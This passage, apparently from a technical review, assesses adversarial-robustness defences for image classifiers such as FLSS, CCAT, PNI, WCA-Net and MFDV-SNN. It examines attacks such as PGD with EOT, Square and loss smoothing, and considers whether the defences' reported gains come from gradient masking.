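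Margin attacks are better at getting past a rejection rule. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. Suppose an attack has pushed that probability down to 0.1. If the other nine classes also have 0.1 each, the votes scatter and FLSS rejects the image. If a single wrong class has the remaining 0.9, FLSS accepts the wrong label. The cross-entropy is 2.3 in both cases, but the margin is zero in the first and large in the second, so only maximising the margin favours the second.

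That explains why both methods did worse, but not why FLSS dropped more. The share of images that AWP always accepted and labelled correctly was 44.06% under both sets of attacks. For FLSS it fell from 51.10% to 43.16%, so the first set had missed successful attacks on about 8% of the test images for FLSS and none for AWP. Some of the difference could come from the network itself, since the FLSS model in the first comparison may have been a different training run. Its clean accuracy from the mean was 80.22% instead of 80.51%. Even so, FLSS's lead depends so much on the choice of attack that it could shrink again. Addepalli and colleagues did not report a worst case over all eight attacks together.

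The five-attack comparison also included a simpler form of voting, in which a network with ordinary PGD adversarial training voted on 100 copies of each test image, each with random pixel noise of up to 32/255. This scored 51.63% after rejection, while the same network scored 59.40% with a plain confidence threshold. Voting over noisy inputs therefore lowered the score on its own, and any benefit in FLSS must depend on training the network with its noise.

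### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele introduced confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) in 2020. It trains a network to assign very low confidence to adversarial images, so that a threshold can reject them. Addepalli and colleagues tested the published CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-20, and found 97.52% accuracy on accepted clean images but zero robust accuracy after rejection.

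CCAT's zero is misleading. The six attacks could get every image rejected, so the numerator, which counts images that were always accepted and correct, was zero. But they made CCAT accept a wrong label on only 8.52% of images, compared with 33.69% for FLSS. For a user who cares only about wrong labels, CCAT did much better in this test.

CCAT's advantage disappears under an attack that Stutz and colleagues designed for it, which adds momentum and backtracking to a margin loss. With a threshold that rejects correct predictions on 10% of clean images, CCAT accepted wrong labels for up to 28.56% of images. Under the same attack, FLSS accepted wrong labels for at most 25.73%, with far fewer rejections.

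CCAT is also very sensitive to harmless noise. At the stricter threshold its developers recommend, it rejects correct predictions on only 1% of clean images, but it rejected 78.6% of images after random changes of 1/255 to the pixel values. An ordinary ResNet-18 classifies 92.4% of such images correctly.

Addepalli and colleagues therefore proposed using both networks. If CCAT accepts an image, FLSS classifies it from the mean and cannot reject it. If CCAT rejects the image, FLSS classifies it by vote and applies its own rejection threshold. With random changes of 1/255, the combination rejected 25.4% of images and classified 89.49% of the rest correctly.

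The combination also lets an attacker bypass the vote with an image that makes CCAT confident. Under the attack designed for CCAT, accepted errors rose to 30.47%, more than for either network alone at the 10% threshold. In the main results, the combination has the same attack figures as FLSS to two decimal places. This would be correct if CCAT rejected every attacked image, but it accepted some from the six attacks. Addepalli and colleagues did not report an attack on both networks at once.

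### Which part of FLSS does the work

Addepalli and colleagues retrained FLSS on CIFAR-10 with one part removed or changed at a time, and tested each version against the same six attacks. KL₁ pulls the codes towards the prior, KL₂ keeps the adversarial image's code close to the clean image's code, and KL₃ and KL₄ make sampled predictions agree with the prediction from the mean.

| Version | Clean, vote | Robust, mean | Robust, vote | Robust after rejection |
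|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLSS | 77.68% | 50.64% | 51.00% | 56.16% |
| No KL₁ | 77.42% | 53.49% | 49.17% | 54.84% |
| KL₁ ten times stronger | 74.51% | 50.11% | 50.56% | 55.25% |
| No KL₂ | 84.07% | 40.60% | 41.31% | 41.92% |
| KL₂ replaced by a pull to the prior | 84.09% | 43.73% | 44.01% | 45.64% |
| No KL₃ | 77.71% | 53.41% | 48.91% | 52.42% |
| No KL₄ | 77.99% | 50.92% | 50.93% | 53.85% |
| No clean update | 65.81% | 53.16% | 48.10% | 58.19% |

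KL₂ matters most by far. Without it, robust accuracy with voting drops by almost ten points, to 41.31%. The model still has a stochastic latent layer with a prior and still trains on adversarial and clean images, but it does much worse than ordinary PGD adversarial training (49.07%), which trains a deterministic network on adversarial images alone and has almost the same clean accuracy. The clean update may explain part of the gap, since it pushes training towards clean accuracy.

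Pulling the adversarial image's code towards the prior, with a weight of 0.1, recovered less than three of the ten points. Keeping the adversarial code close to the clean one is what helps, and a deterministic network could also do this by penalising the distance between the two sets of features. The published runs don't include such a network, so nobody knows how much of FLSS's small lead over AWP comes from the noise.

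The prior has a weaker effect, and its direction depends on how predictions are made. Removing KL₁ lowers robust accuracy from 51.00% to 49.17% with voting, but raises it from 50.64% to 53.49% when the mean is used. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the best version of FLSS has no prior and no noise at test time. It is 2.5 points more robust than the full method with voting, and its clean accuracy of 80.08% is 2.4 points higher.

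The 53.49% may be too high. Addepalli and colleagues do not say whether they switched the noise off while building the adversarial images or only while classifying them. If they attacked the sampled network, the images may have been less effective when the network classified from the mean. Removing KL₃, the term that keeps the two predictions close on adversarial images, gives almost the same pattern, with 48.91% from voting and 53.41% from the mean. An attack with the noise off throughout would show whether the figure is too high.

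Robust accuracy after rejection is misleading as a headline figure. The version without the clean update has the highest value in the table, 58.19%, because it rejects so many images it might otherwise misclassify. However, it classifies only 65.81% of clean images correctly and has lower robust accuracy with voting than the full method. The share of images under attack that it always accepts and labels correctly is only 37.47%, compared with 43.16% for full FLSS.

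### More draws, more steps and more restarts

FLSS draws random samples, so its robustness might come from noisy gradients. Addepalli and colleagues tested this by adding EOT to 100-step PGD, with up to 100 noise draws per step.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 after rejection | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one draw | 54.00% | 65.65% | 29.16% | 47.83% |
| 10 draws | 54.40% | 66.61% | 30.16% | 53.96% |
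| 50 draws | 54.60% | 66.82% | 30.00% | 53.95% |
| 100 draws | 54.60% | 67.12% | 30.08% | 54.01% |

Averaging did not strengthen the attack, which is the best evidence that sampling does not protect FLSS from PGD. The design makes this result plausible. The noise enters just before a single-layer head, and training penalises disagreement between samples, so one draw may already give a good gradient.

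The test is less informative about the scores after rejection. On CIFAR-10, FLSS scores 65.65% under plain PGD, almost ten points higher than under the six attacks. The margin attacks account for that gap, but Addepalli and colleagues did not combine them with EOT. On CIFAR-100, averaging even made PGD six points weaker after rejection. The cross-entropy loss could be responsible. A cleaner gradient may lower the correct class's probability in every sample without favouring one wrong class, in which case the votes would scatter and the image would be rejected.

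Averaging matters for AutoPGD too. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), which looks at classifiers that alter each image at random before labelling it, found AutoAttack with ten-draw EOT much weaker than a simpler EOT attack. An attacker facing a random model should look for images with a high average loss, but AutoAttack keeps any image that the model misclassifies once. For FLSS, a single unlucky draw could make an attack look successful when the vote over 100 samples would still be right.

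Giving PGD more steps or restarts made almost no difference to the accuracy of FLSS without rejection. On CIFAR-10 it was 54.61% under 100 steps, 54.55% under 1,000 steps and 54.57% under 100 steps with 10 restarts, whereas restarts had brought VIB down to zero on MNIST. A stable score shows that one attack has stopped improving, but a different loss can still find more adversarial images. AWP was just as stable under PGD, at about 53.9%, and the six attacks lowered it to 49.80%. On CIFAR-100 the choice of attack also changes the ranking, since AWP leads FLSS under plain PGD, 31.28% to 29.16%.

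Addepalli and colleagues found no sign of gradient masking in two further checks. Accuracy under seven-step PGD fell to zero as the perturbation limit grew, and the loss on single-step adversarial images rose steadily with the size of the perturbation. They ran both checks with the noise off, so they tested the encoder and head but not the sampling.

If a deployed FLSS classifier reused one stored set of noise vectors, a white-box attacker who knew them could compute the average gradient exactly from the 100 codes used in the vote, instead of estimating it. Reusing the noise would also make the forward pass deterministic, as the leaderboard requires.

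### Attacks designed for FLSS

Addepalli and colleagues designed ten adaptive attacks and ran them on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Six try to cause a wrong label:

- Two choose an image from another class and try to give the attacked image the same code. One matches the whole latent distribution and the other only the means. Each runs once for each of the ten classes and counts the worst result.
- Two push the code as far as possible from that of the clean image.
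- One matches the means and also shrinks the variance, so that the votes agree and FLSS accepts the wrong label.
- One draws all 100 samples and pushes every one towards the same randomly chosen class.

The strongest of the six adaptive attacks was the first, which matched the whole distribution. It reduced FLSS to 58.50% accuracy without rejection and 69.71% with it. On the same images, plain PGD reduced accuracy to 53.30% and 67.40%, and the six standard attacks together reduced it to 50.40% and 55.39%. Because the adaptive attack was weaker than plain PGD, its result gives no new reason to trust FLSS.

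These attacks had two disadvantages. Training with KL₂ directly opposes any attempt to move the code away from the clean image's code. Copying the code of a particular image from another class is also harder than crossing the nearest decision boundary, although Tramèr and colleagues found such feature attacks effective against many detectors. They recommend attacks that stay close to plain gradient descent and use a loss that accurately tracks the attacker's success.

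For FLSS, such an attack would maximise the average margin of a wrong class over many samples. The last attack on the list comes closest, and FLSS kept 70.20% accuracy under it, but it aims at one random class, which may be hard to reach. Most of the others drew only one sample per step or worked directly on the encoder's output. Repeating the 100-sample attack for each of the nine wrong classes would have been a much more demanding test.

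The other four attacks are designed to force a rejection. The most effective one maximises the entropy of the class probabilities, making them as even as possible. It caused 50.8% of the CIFAR-10 images to be rejected, slightly more than the 49.5% rejected under the six standard attacks, which were not designed to cause rejections. The other three reached 32% to 35%. On CIFAR-100, adding the entropy attack raised the share of images that an attacker could get rejected from 65.61% to 72.28%. The limit on rejections was motivated by self-driving cars, where an attacker who can make the classifier reject most images may not need to make it misclassify them.

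### The Square attack

Addepalli and colleagues also ran Square, the query-only attack that Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues introduced in *Square Attack* (2019). Without rejection, FLSS kept 70.40% accuracy under Square on CIFAR-10 and 40.35% on CIFAR-100, compared with 55.52% and 30.96% for AWP. The gradient attacks lowered FLSS's accuracy much further than Square did, and Addepalli and colleagues concluded that FLSS does not mask gradients.

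The size of the gap suggests another explanation, which is that randomness may have hampered Square's search. If the classifier's scores vary at random, Square will keep some useless changes and discard some good ones. Accuracy under Square was about 6 points higher than under the six gradient attacks for AWP, and 19 points higher for FLSS. Since the two networks are almost equally robust under gradient attacks, it would be surprising if FLSS were really 15 points more robust to a search for the same kind of image.

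Other researchers have used this effect deliberately. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, found that adding a little noise to the pixels neutralised most query-based attacks. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, added noise to hidden features at prediction time, which is closer to FLSS. This noise raised an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the Square attack with 1,000 queries from 32.5% to 77.8%.

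Such a rise does not necessarily mean fewer adversarial images. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the noisy network's average prediction is the same as the original network's. Under this assumption, any image that fools the original network also fools the noisy one on average, and the attack has failed to find it.

Attackers can recover much of the success they lose to random noise by repeating each query and averaging the answers. For a VGG19 network with feature noise and no adversarial training, accuracy under the Square attack was 58.4% after 10,000 queries. When the attacker used the same number of queries in sets of ten repeats, accuracy fell to 23.1%. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of random defences. In its tests on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Square's success rate fell from 99.4% to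 80.5% with noise on the input and to 64.1% with noise on the output scores, so the effect depends heavily on where the noise is added.

Addepalli and colleagues do not say whether they drew new noise for each of Square's queries, so it is unclear how far this applies to FLSS. If they kept the noise fixed, random answers cannot explain why Square was weaker. Vote counts could still have hampered the search if Square received them instead of probabilities, because they change only in steps of one vote and hide small improvements. Running Square on the prediction from the mean would test both explanations. A weakened Square attack is weak evidence for or against gradient masking, and the EOT results are better evidence.

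The transfer attacks were too weak to be a useful test of FLSS. Addepalli and colleagues built adversarial images on an undefended ResNet-18, and these lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than two points for FLSS and less than three for AWP. Images built on the AWP network would probably have transferred better to FLSS, since both were trained adversarially.

### No independent re-test

As of late 2026, no one outside the group that developed FLSS appears to have re-evaluated or replicated it, although its code and trained networks have been public since 2021.

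Anyone who re-tests FLSS will have to use standard tools carefully. AutoAttack has a mode for random classifiers, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes a flaw in how its code selects images. Correcting the flaw lowered the measured accuracy of some random defences by up to ten points, to about the level found by PGD with ten-draw EOT. An error of that size could exceed FLSS's lead over AWP, which is about one point without rejection and three with it.

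Adv-BNN is a similar defence that combines adversarial training with random weights instead of random features. *Comment on "Adv-BNN"* (2019) adapted PGD to the randomness and found that the reported gain came from an insufficient attack. It then used the adapted attack during training, which produced a more robust network than the original Adv-BNN. FLSS training uses a single noise draw for each adversarial image, so it might benefit from the same change.

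## Latent noise that is learned without a fixed prior

VIB, CEB and FLSS all use a KL penalty to hold the latent codes near a reference distribution. It isn't clear that this helps robustness, since removing the prior from FLSS lowered its robust accuracy by less than two points when it predicted by voting and raised it when it predicted from the mean. Several other designs learn their noise without a prior. The comparison is imperfect because these designs also differ in where they add noise and whether they use adversarial training. Their developers reported robust accuracy of up to 79.6% on CIFAR-10, but under stronger attacks most of these designs have had lower robust accuracy than ordinary adversarial training.

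### Noise added to a finished network

The simplest case is untrained noise. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) added normally distributed noise to the activations (the values that layers pass on) of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, without retraining it. The noise gave no robustness to FGSM, even though the attacker had to average gradients over many noise draws. Accuracy fell quickly as either the perturbation or the noise grew. Noise on the weights did not help either, nor did dropout, even in networks trained with dropout.

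Adding internal noise to a network trained without it mostly damages the network. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02, added at test time, reduced a network's accuracy to chance. The network had to be trained with the noise to recover its clean accuracy.

Dhillon and colleagues' own method, stochastic activation pruning, switches off activations at random, mainly small ones, and scales up the rest. It seemed to work much better. Under an iterative attack with a limit of 4/255, the pruned network kept 76.7% accuracy, while the original kept 31.0%. But adversarial images made on the original network lowered the pruned network's accuracy to 50.8%. The direct attack therefore failed to find many adversarial images, which Dhillon and colleagues attributed to noisier gradients and the large amount of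 computation needed to attack a random network.

### Learned noise with adversarial training

*Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) learns the amount of noise during training. The method, PNI, adds α·η to each value in a layer, where η is random noise with the same spread as the layer's values and α is a learned coefficient, one per layer, that starts at 0.25. PNI adds the noise to the weights by default, but can also add it to the activations.

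With ordinary training on clean images, every α in a ResNet-20 fell below 0.01, and seven-step PGD reduced accuracy to zero. In VIB, the KL penalty prevents the noise from collapsing like this. Adversarial training preserved the noise in a few early layers, where α reached 0.77. The network's accuracy was then 84.9% on clean images and 45.9% under PGD, the latter 6.8 points higher than for the same network adversarially trained without noise.

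That gain disappears under EOT. PNI passed the five-item checklist for gradient masking in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, which tested it on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on 100 ImageNet classes, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, accuracy was 50.94% without noise and 60.60% with the default version of PNI. Averaging each gradient over 25 noise draws lowered PNI's accuracy to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network less robust. Clean accuracy was 3.9 points higher with PNI than without noise, which suggests that the noise had also weakened the attack used in training.

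In *Learn2Perturb* (Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues, 2020), each feature after each convolution has its own learned noise level, which is the same for every image. Training alternates between updating the network's weights and updating the noise levels, with the other held fixed each time. To stop the noise from vanishing, the loss includes a term that rewards larger noise and weakens as training proceeds, and the noise levels have a fixed minimum.

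Combined with adversarial training, this gave a ResNet-18 85.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.1% under seven-step PGD at 8/255. EOT with 80 draws lowered the accuracy under attack to 53.3%. The same network adversarially trained without noise scored 43.9% under plain PGD. That baseline is weak, because the ResNet-18 that Addepalli and colleagues trained with PGD kept 49.07% under six stronger attacks.

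Jeddi and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose confidence setting controls how far past the decision boundary the attacker must push an image. At a setting of 0, Learn2Perturb kept 83.6% accuracy, and the adversarially trained network without noise kept none. Learn2Perturb's accuracy was 34.8% at a setting of 5. Sampling noise can easily push an image back when it is barely over the boundary, so much of the advantage at low settings probably came from attacks that stopped too early.

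### A reward for entropy in place of the prior

The design closest to VIB without its prior is SE-SNN, from *Simple and Effective Stochastic Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021). It also computes a mean and a variance for each feature just before the classification head, and it trains only on clean images. It replaces the KL penalty with a reward for the noise's entropy, which measures how spread out the noise is.

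The entropy of one Gaussian latent variable is (ln σ² + ln 2πe)/2. A loss that rewards this entropy keeps the −ln σ² term of VIB's KL penalty, which stops σ from shrinking. It drops the μ² term, which pulls μ towards zero, and the σ² term, which stops σ from growing.

Without those two terms, nothing fixes the scale of the codes, and the same would be true of FLSS without KL₁. Scaling the codes up tenfold and the head's weights down to match adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, of entropy per latent variable without changing any prediction. SE-SNN limits the entropy reward with a margin. A network can also keep the noise large but make it harmless by moving the class means much further apart, which the prior in VIB would discourage.

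On CIFAR-10, SE-SNN reportedly had 92.3% clean accuracy and 74.3% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255. The FGSM result is weak evidence of robustness, because VIB also did well against FGSM but failed against PGD.

### WCA-Net and its theorem

Most of these methods have no theory that says how much noise helps. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2021), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, derived their training loss from a bound on the damage an attacker can do. Their network, WCA-Net, adds noise to the features just before the last linear layer:

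h(x) = W(f(x) + z) + b,

where f is the encoder, W and b are the head's weights and biases, and z is normally distributed noise with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The noise values for different features can be correlated, whereas VIB, SE-SNN and Learn2Perturb draw them independently. Training learns a triangular matrix L, and multiplying independent standard normal draws by L gives noise with covariance Σ = LLᵀ. The distribution is the same for every image. An extra layer first reduces the number of features to 32 for ten classes or 256 for a hundred, which keeps Σ small.

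The theorem covers a classifier that predicts +1 or −1 from the sign of a single score. Without noise, the score is s = wᵀf(x) + b, where w is the head's weight vector. The noise adds a normally distributed error with variance wᵀΣw. For label y, the probability of a wrong answer is Φ(−ys/√(wᵀΣw)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Let Δ be the most that an attacker can change the noise-free score within the perturbation limit. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so the attack can raise the probability of error by at most

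Δ / √(2π wᵀΣw).

More noise in the direction of w makes this bound smaller. Suppose there are two features, w is (1, 1), and the noise on each feature has variance 1. An image with label +1 has a noise-free score of 2, and an attacker can lower that score by 1.

| | Independent noise | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the score, wᵀΣw | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Bound on the extra error | 28.2% | 21.0% |
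| Error on the clean image | 7.9% | 14.6% |
| Error under attack | 24.0% | 29.9% |
| Actual extra error | 16.1% | 15.3% |

Correlating the noise tightens the bound and slightly narrows the gap between clean and attacked error, but it raises both errors. The theorem allows this because it limits only the gap, and even a classifier that guesses at random has no gap. The cross-entropy term in the training loss therefore has to keep the clean error low.

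The bound is also useless when Δ is large. If the attacker in the example can lower the score by 5 instead of 1, the bound for correlated noise is 105%, which any classifier satisfies, while the actual error under attack is about 94%. In general, the bound exceeds 100% once the attacker can move the score by about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the score's noise. In an ordinary deep network, small pixel changes can move the score a lot, and WCA-Net's loss has no term that reduces Δ.

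Eustratiadis and colleagues checked the theorem on linear classifiers that separate the digits 0 and 1, where Δ is easy to compute exactly. The bound held at every attack strength and was informative for small perturbations. They did not compute the bound for their deep networks, so the theorem does not certify any of the accuracy figures below.

### The alignment loss

WCA-Net's training loss is the cross-entropy minus an alignment term, the sum of ln(wᵢᵀΣwᵢ) over all classes i, where wᵢ is the weight vector for class i and Σ is the noise covariance. The term is largest when the noise is strongest in the directions that the head uses to tell the classes apart. Correlated noise can align with weight vectors pointing in any direction, while independent noise can only be strongest along the axes of the feature space. The logarithm keeps the term from outgrowing the cross-entropy.

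Training could also increase the alignment term by making the weights larger. Doubling every wᵢ multiplies wᵢᵀΣwᵢ by four, which adds ln 4, or about 1.39, per class. This does not improve robustness, because Δ also doubles and the bound stays the same. Eustratiadis and colleagues therefore penalise large values in the head's weights and in the covariance matrix. They also tried fixed limits on the size of both, but accuracy under PGD was 53.2%, compared with 71.4% with the penalty.

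The method still has two loopholes. First, the penalty does not cover the encoder, so training can scale up the features until the noise hardly matters. The second arises when the theorem's two-class argument is extended to more classes. A prediction depends on differences between class scores, so the noise that matters between classes i and j has variance (wᵢ − wⱼ)ᵀΣ(wᵢ − wⱼ). If all the weight vectors share a component, noise along it shifts every score by the same amount, which increases the alignment term without changing the predictions.

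### WCA-Net's results and what they suggest

WCA-Net used a ResNet-18 encoder and was trained only on clean images. The PGD attack used a perturbation limit of 8/255, ten steps, and EOT with 50 draws per step.

| Network | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.3% | 3.9% | 72.2% | 1.2% |
| WCA-Net, independent noise | 93.1% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.8% |
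| WCA-Net, correlated noise | 93.2% | 71.4% | 70.1% | 42.7% |

If the 71.4% were real, a small network without adversarial training would almost match the best leaderboard entry of late 2026. The attack was too weak to support that claim. Each step was a tenth of the limit, so ten steps could move a pixel value by at most 8. The allowed range is 16 wide, so an attack that randomly started near one edge could not reach the other.

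EOT had some effect, since accuracy without it was 75.1%. But the strongest evidence of gradient masking comes from another test in the same paper, which compared Square with PGD using 100 random restarts.

| Perturbation limit | WCA-Net, PGD | WCA-Net, Square |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 73.2% | 51.7% |
| 4/255 | 72.1% | 50.4% |
| 8/255 | 71.2% | 49.0% |
| 16/255 | 69.7% | 48.8% |
| 32/255 | 56.4% | 44.3% |
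| 128/255 | 10.5% | 28.6% |

At 8/255, Square lowered accuracy by 22 points more than PGD did, although it uses no gradients. Addepalli and colleagues found the opposite for FLSS. Eustratiadis and colleagues argued that black-box attacks were weaker than white-box ones, but their evidence was a one-pixel attack that left accuracy at 90.8%.

PGD's results are also odd. It took 20 points off the clean accuracy at 1/255, but only another 3.5 points at 16/255. Square's figures are unreliable too, because it left accuracy well above chance at 128/255. The true accuracy at 8/255 could therefore be well below 49.0%.

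One control experiment is even harder to reconcile with real robustness. Eustratiadis and colleagues trained a network without noise, froze it, and then trained only the noise. Clean accuracy was 93.1%, and accuracy under PGD was 41.6%, compared with 3.9% for the undefended network. The encoder and head had not changed, so any image that pushed the undefended network's score well past the boundary would do the same here. The noise was too weak to change many clean predictions, so it could not reliably correct the predictions for such images. PGD probably failed to find them. Attacking the frozen network without noise, then trying the resulting images on the network with noise, would have tested this.

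Adding adversarial training to WCA-Net gave no benefit. It lowered clean accuracy to 88.1% and left accuracy under PGD at 70.4%. The noise may also have obstructed the attack used in training, which would explain the result.

### MFDV-SNN

*Rethinking Feature Uncertainty in Stochastic Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes the largest claim. Its method, MFDV-SNN, adds independent noise to the features before the last layer. It also adds two terms to the cross-entropy loss. One rewards a large ln σ for each feature, with no upper limit, and the other penalises large weights. Yang and colleagues reasoned that more uncertainty would force the network to find a more stable representation.

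With a ResNet-18 trained only on clean images, they reported 93.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 79.6% under ten-step PGD at 8/255. EOT with 80 draws reduced the PGD accuracy only slightly, to 79.2%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 69.4% and PGD accuracy was 37.3%. The CIFAR-10 PGD accuracy is higher than any credible result for adversarial training, even in late 2026.

Other results in the same paper make it hard to believe:

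- Square beat PGD at a limit of 32/255, leaving 18.6% accuracy while PGD with 100 steps left 26.4%.
- Changing five pixels lowered accuracy to 68.0%, although Yang and colleagues compared PGD only with one-pixel and two-pixel attacks when they argued against gradient masking. Pixel attacks can change each chosen pixel completely, so this comparison is less direct than the one with Square.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack left 83.5% accuracy even at a confidence setting of 5. As in the VIB tests, it had no fixed perturbation limit, so a high score suggests that the search failed.

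EOT corrects for randomness in the gradient at one image, but it does not help if the average loss is itself flat or jagged. The small effect of EOT therefore does not rule out gradient masking in MFDV-SNN. No one appears to have published an independent attack on MFDV-SNN as of late 2026.

### Smoothing the loss during the attack

The four researchers behind WCA-Net later attacked their own defence. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, plotted the loss around a test image for several noisy networks and found rough surfaces, on which the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the direction of higher loss. Their remedy is to average the gradient over nearby images as well as over noise draws:

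gradient ≈ (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(x + ηᵢ; εⱼ).

Here L is the loss, each ηᵢ is a small random change to all the pixels, and each εⱼ is a draw of the network's internal noise. With m = n = 16, every step averages 256 gradients. EOT by itself averages only over εⱼ, at a single image. Averaging over ηᵢ approximates the Weierstrass transform, which blurs a function with a normal distribution and so removes small bumps.

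The table shows robust accuracy at 8/255 for ResNet-18 networks. Eustratiadis and colleagues retrained every network, so the results under plain PGD differ from the original ones.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, PGD with 10 steps | CIFAR-10, PGD with 100 steps | CIFAR-10, smoothed PGD with 100 steps | CIFAR-100, smoothed PGD with 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4% | 31.4% | 13.7% | 9.4% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 20.5% | 18.2% | 10.3% |
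| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 13.9% | 12.5% | 5.9% |
| WCA-Net | 61.7% | 58.6% | 37.6% | 10.8% |

For Learn2Perturb and SE-SNN, most of the drop in accuracy came from using more attack steps. Smoothing mattered more for PNI and WCA-Net. A separate test with ten steps shows why EOT had not revealed the problem. EOT alone lowered PNI's accuracy from 50.6% to 49.1% and smoothing alone lowered it to 48.7%, but together they lowered it to 34.8%. WCA-Net's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 58.4% with EOT, 61.1% with smoothing and 53.3% with both.

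The results for PNI and Learn2Perturb are surprisingly poor for methods that include adversarial training. Either the noise seriously impaired that training or the retrained networks were worse than the originals. Comparing SE-SNN with CEB avoids this problem, since neither uses adversarial training. SE-SNN kept 12.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the best CEB network kept 15.8% under Korshunova and colleagues' combined attack. The attacks differ, so the three-point gap means little. But the two results don't suggest that CEB's reference distributions add much robustness beyond what noise alone provides.

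WCA-Net's 37.6% is still well above zero, and its theorem may have led to some real improvement. But the figure is an upper bound, and the smoothed attack used the cross-entropy loss, with no margin loss or transferred images. Under the same attack, a larger WCA-Net built on a WideResNet-34-10 kept 44.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, four times as much as the ResNet-18 version. A difference this large suggests that the attack was still missing adversarial images, although a larger network can be more robust. Even if the 37.6% on CIFAR-10 is accurate, it is below what ordinary adversarial training achieves with the same kind of network.

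Eustratiadis and colleagues concluded that a rough loss surface is a form of gradient masking and not an adequate defence.

### Noise shaped by changes to the image

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, June 2026) returned to correlated noise but chose the correlations differently. The method was inspired by the brain, whose responses to the same image vary from one viewing to the next. The researchers ran clean and altered copies of the training images through a small convolutional network and recorded how the activations of one layer changed. They then gave the noise the covariance of those changes, rather than learning the noise by gradient descent. This noise is strongest in the directions that the alteration disturbs most.

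They then froze the network up to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean images with the noise switched on. For comparison, they used noise with the same variances but no correlations, and noise with equal variance everywhere. All three kinds of noise had the same total variance. The table shows accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with the noise in the second convolutional layer. The adversarial limit of 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 41/255.

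| Change to the image | Correlated noise | Uncorrelated noise | Equal noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD, limit 0.16 | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square, limit 0.16 | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Black square over part of the image | 78% | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

The gains on blur, rotation and hidden patches are more convincing because no attacker is involved, but they are narrow. The noise in each row came from the same kind of alteration as the test, and noise derived from one kind of natural alteration usually did little against another. Noise derived from one adversarial attack, however, did work against others. Noise derived from random pixel changes worked about as well, and against AutoPGD at a limit of 0.18 it gave 33% accuracy, compared with 25% for noise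 derived from AutoPGD itself.

The adversarial results need more caution. AutoPGD is a good attack on deterministic networks, but Preble and colleagues do not describe averaging its gradients over noise draws, and they did not attack the noisy networks with the smoothed method of 2022. The frozen early layers remained just as sensitive to adversarial changes, so any real improvement had to come from the retrained later layers. Stronger noise improved the scores against gradient attacks but lowered clean accuracy.

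Adversarial training did better in the same study. Against PGD with a limit of 0.1, it kept 74% accuracy, while correlated noise kept 57%.

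## Classifiers that keep the autoencoder's decoder

Most classifiers with a stochastic latent layer discard the autoencoder's decoder. A classifier that keeps it can turn the latent code back into an image and compare the result with the input. When Maggipinto and colleagues altered a 0 so that their classifier labelled it 6, the decoder produced something like a 6. The difference between the two images could have exposed the attack, but their classifier did not check for it. Other designs use the decoder during classification. Two estimate how plausible the image is for each class, and a third, CARSO, reconstructs the image before classifying it.

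### One cluster per class

Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, gave each class its own normal distribution in the latent space. CEB does the same, but its centres are learned, and these are fixed. With ten digits there are ten latent variables, and each digit's centre has a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. The encoder f predicts only a mean, and the noise ε has a fixed variance. For an image x of class y, the training loss is

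‖x − g(f(x) + ε)‖² + α‖f(x) − μ_y‖²,

where g is the decoder, μ_y is the class centre and α sets the balance. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second pulls the code towards its centre. The classifier needs no separate head because it simply picks the class with the nearest centre.

The noise is meant to train the decoder to produce a sensible image from any code near a centre. It is far too small to hide an attack. On MNIST its variance is 1/3000, a standard deviation of about 0.018, while any two centres are 1.41 apart, or 77 standard deviations. When Ghosh and colleagues let the network learn the variance instead, as VIB does, the reconstructions became blurry and the network detected far fewer attacks.

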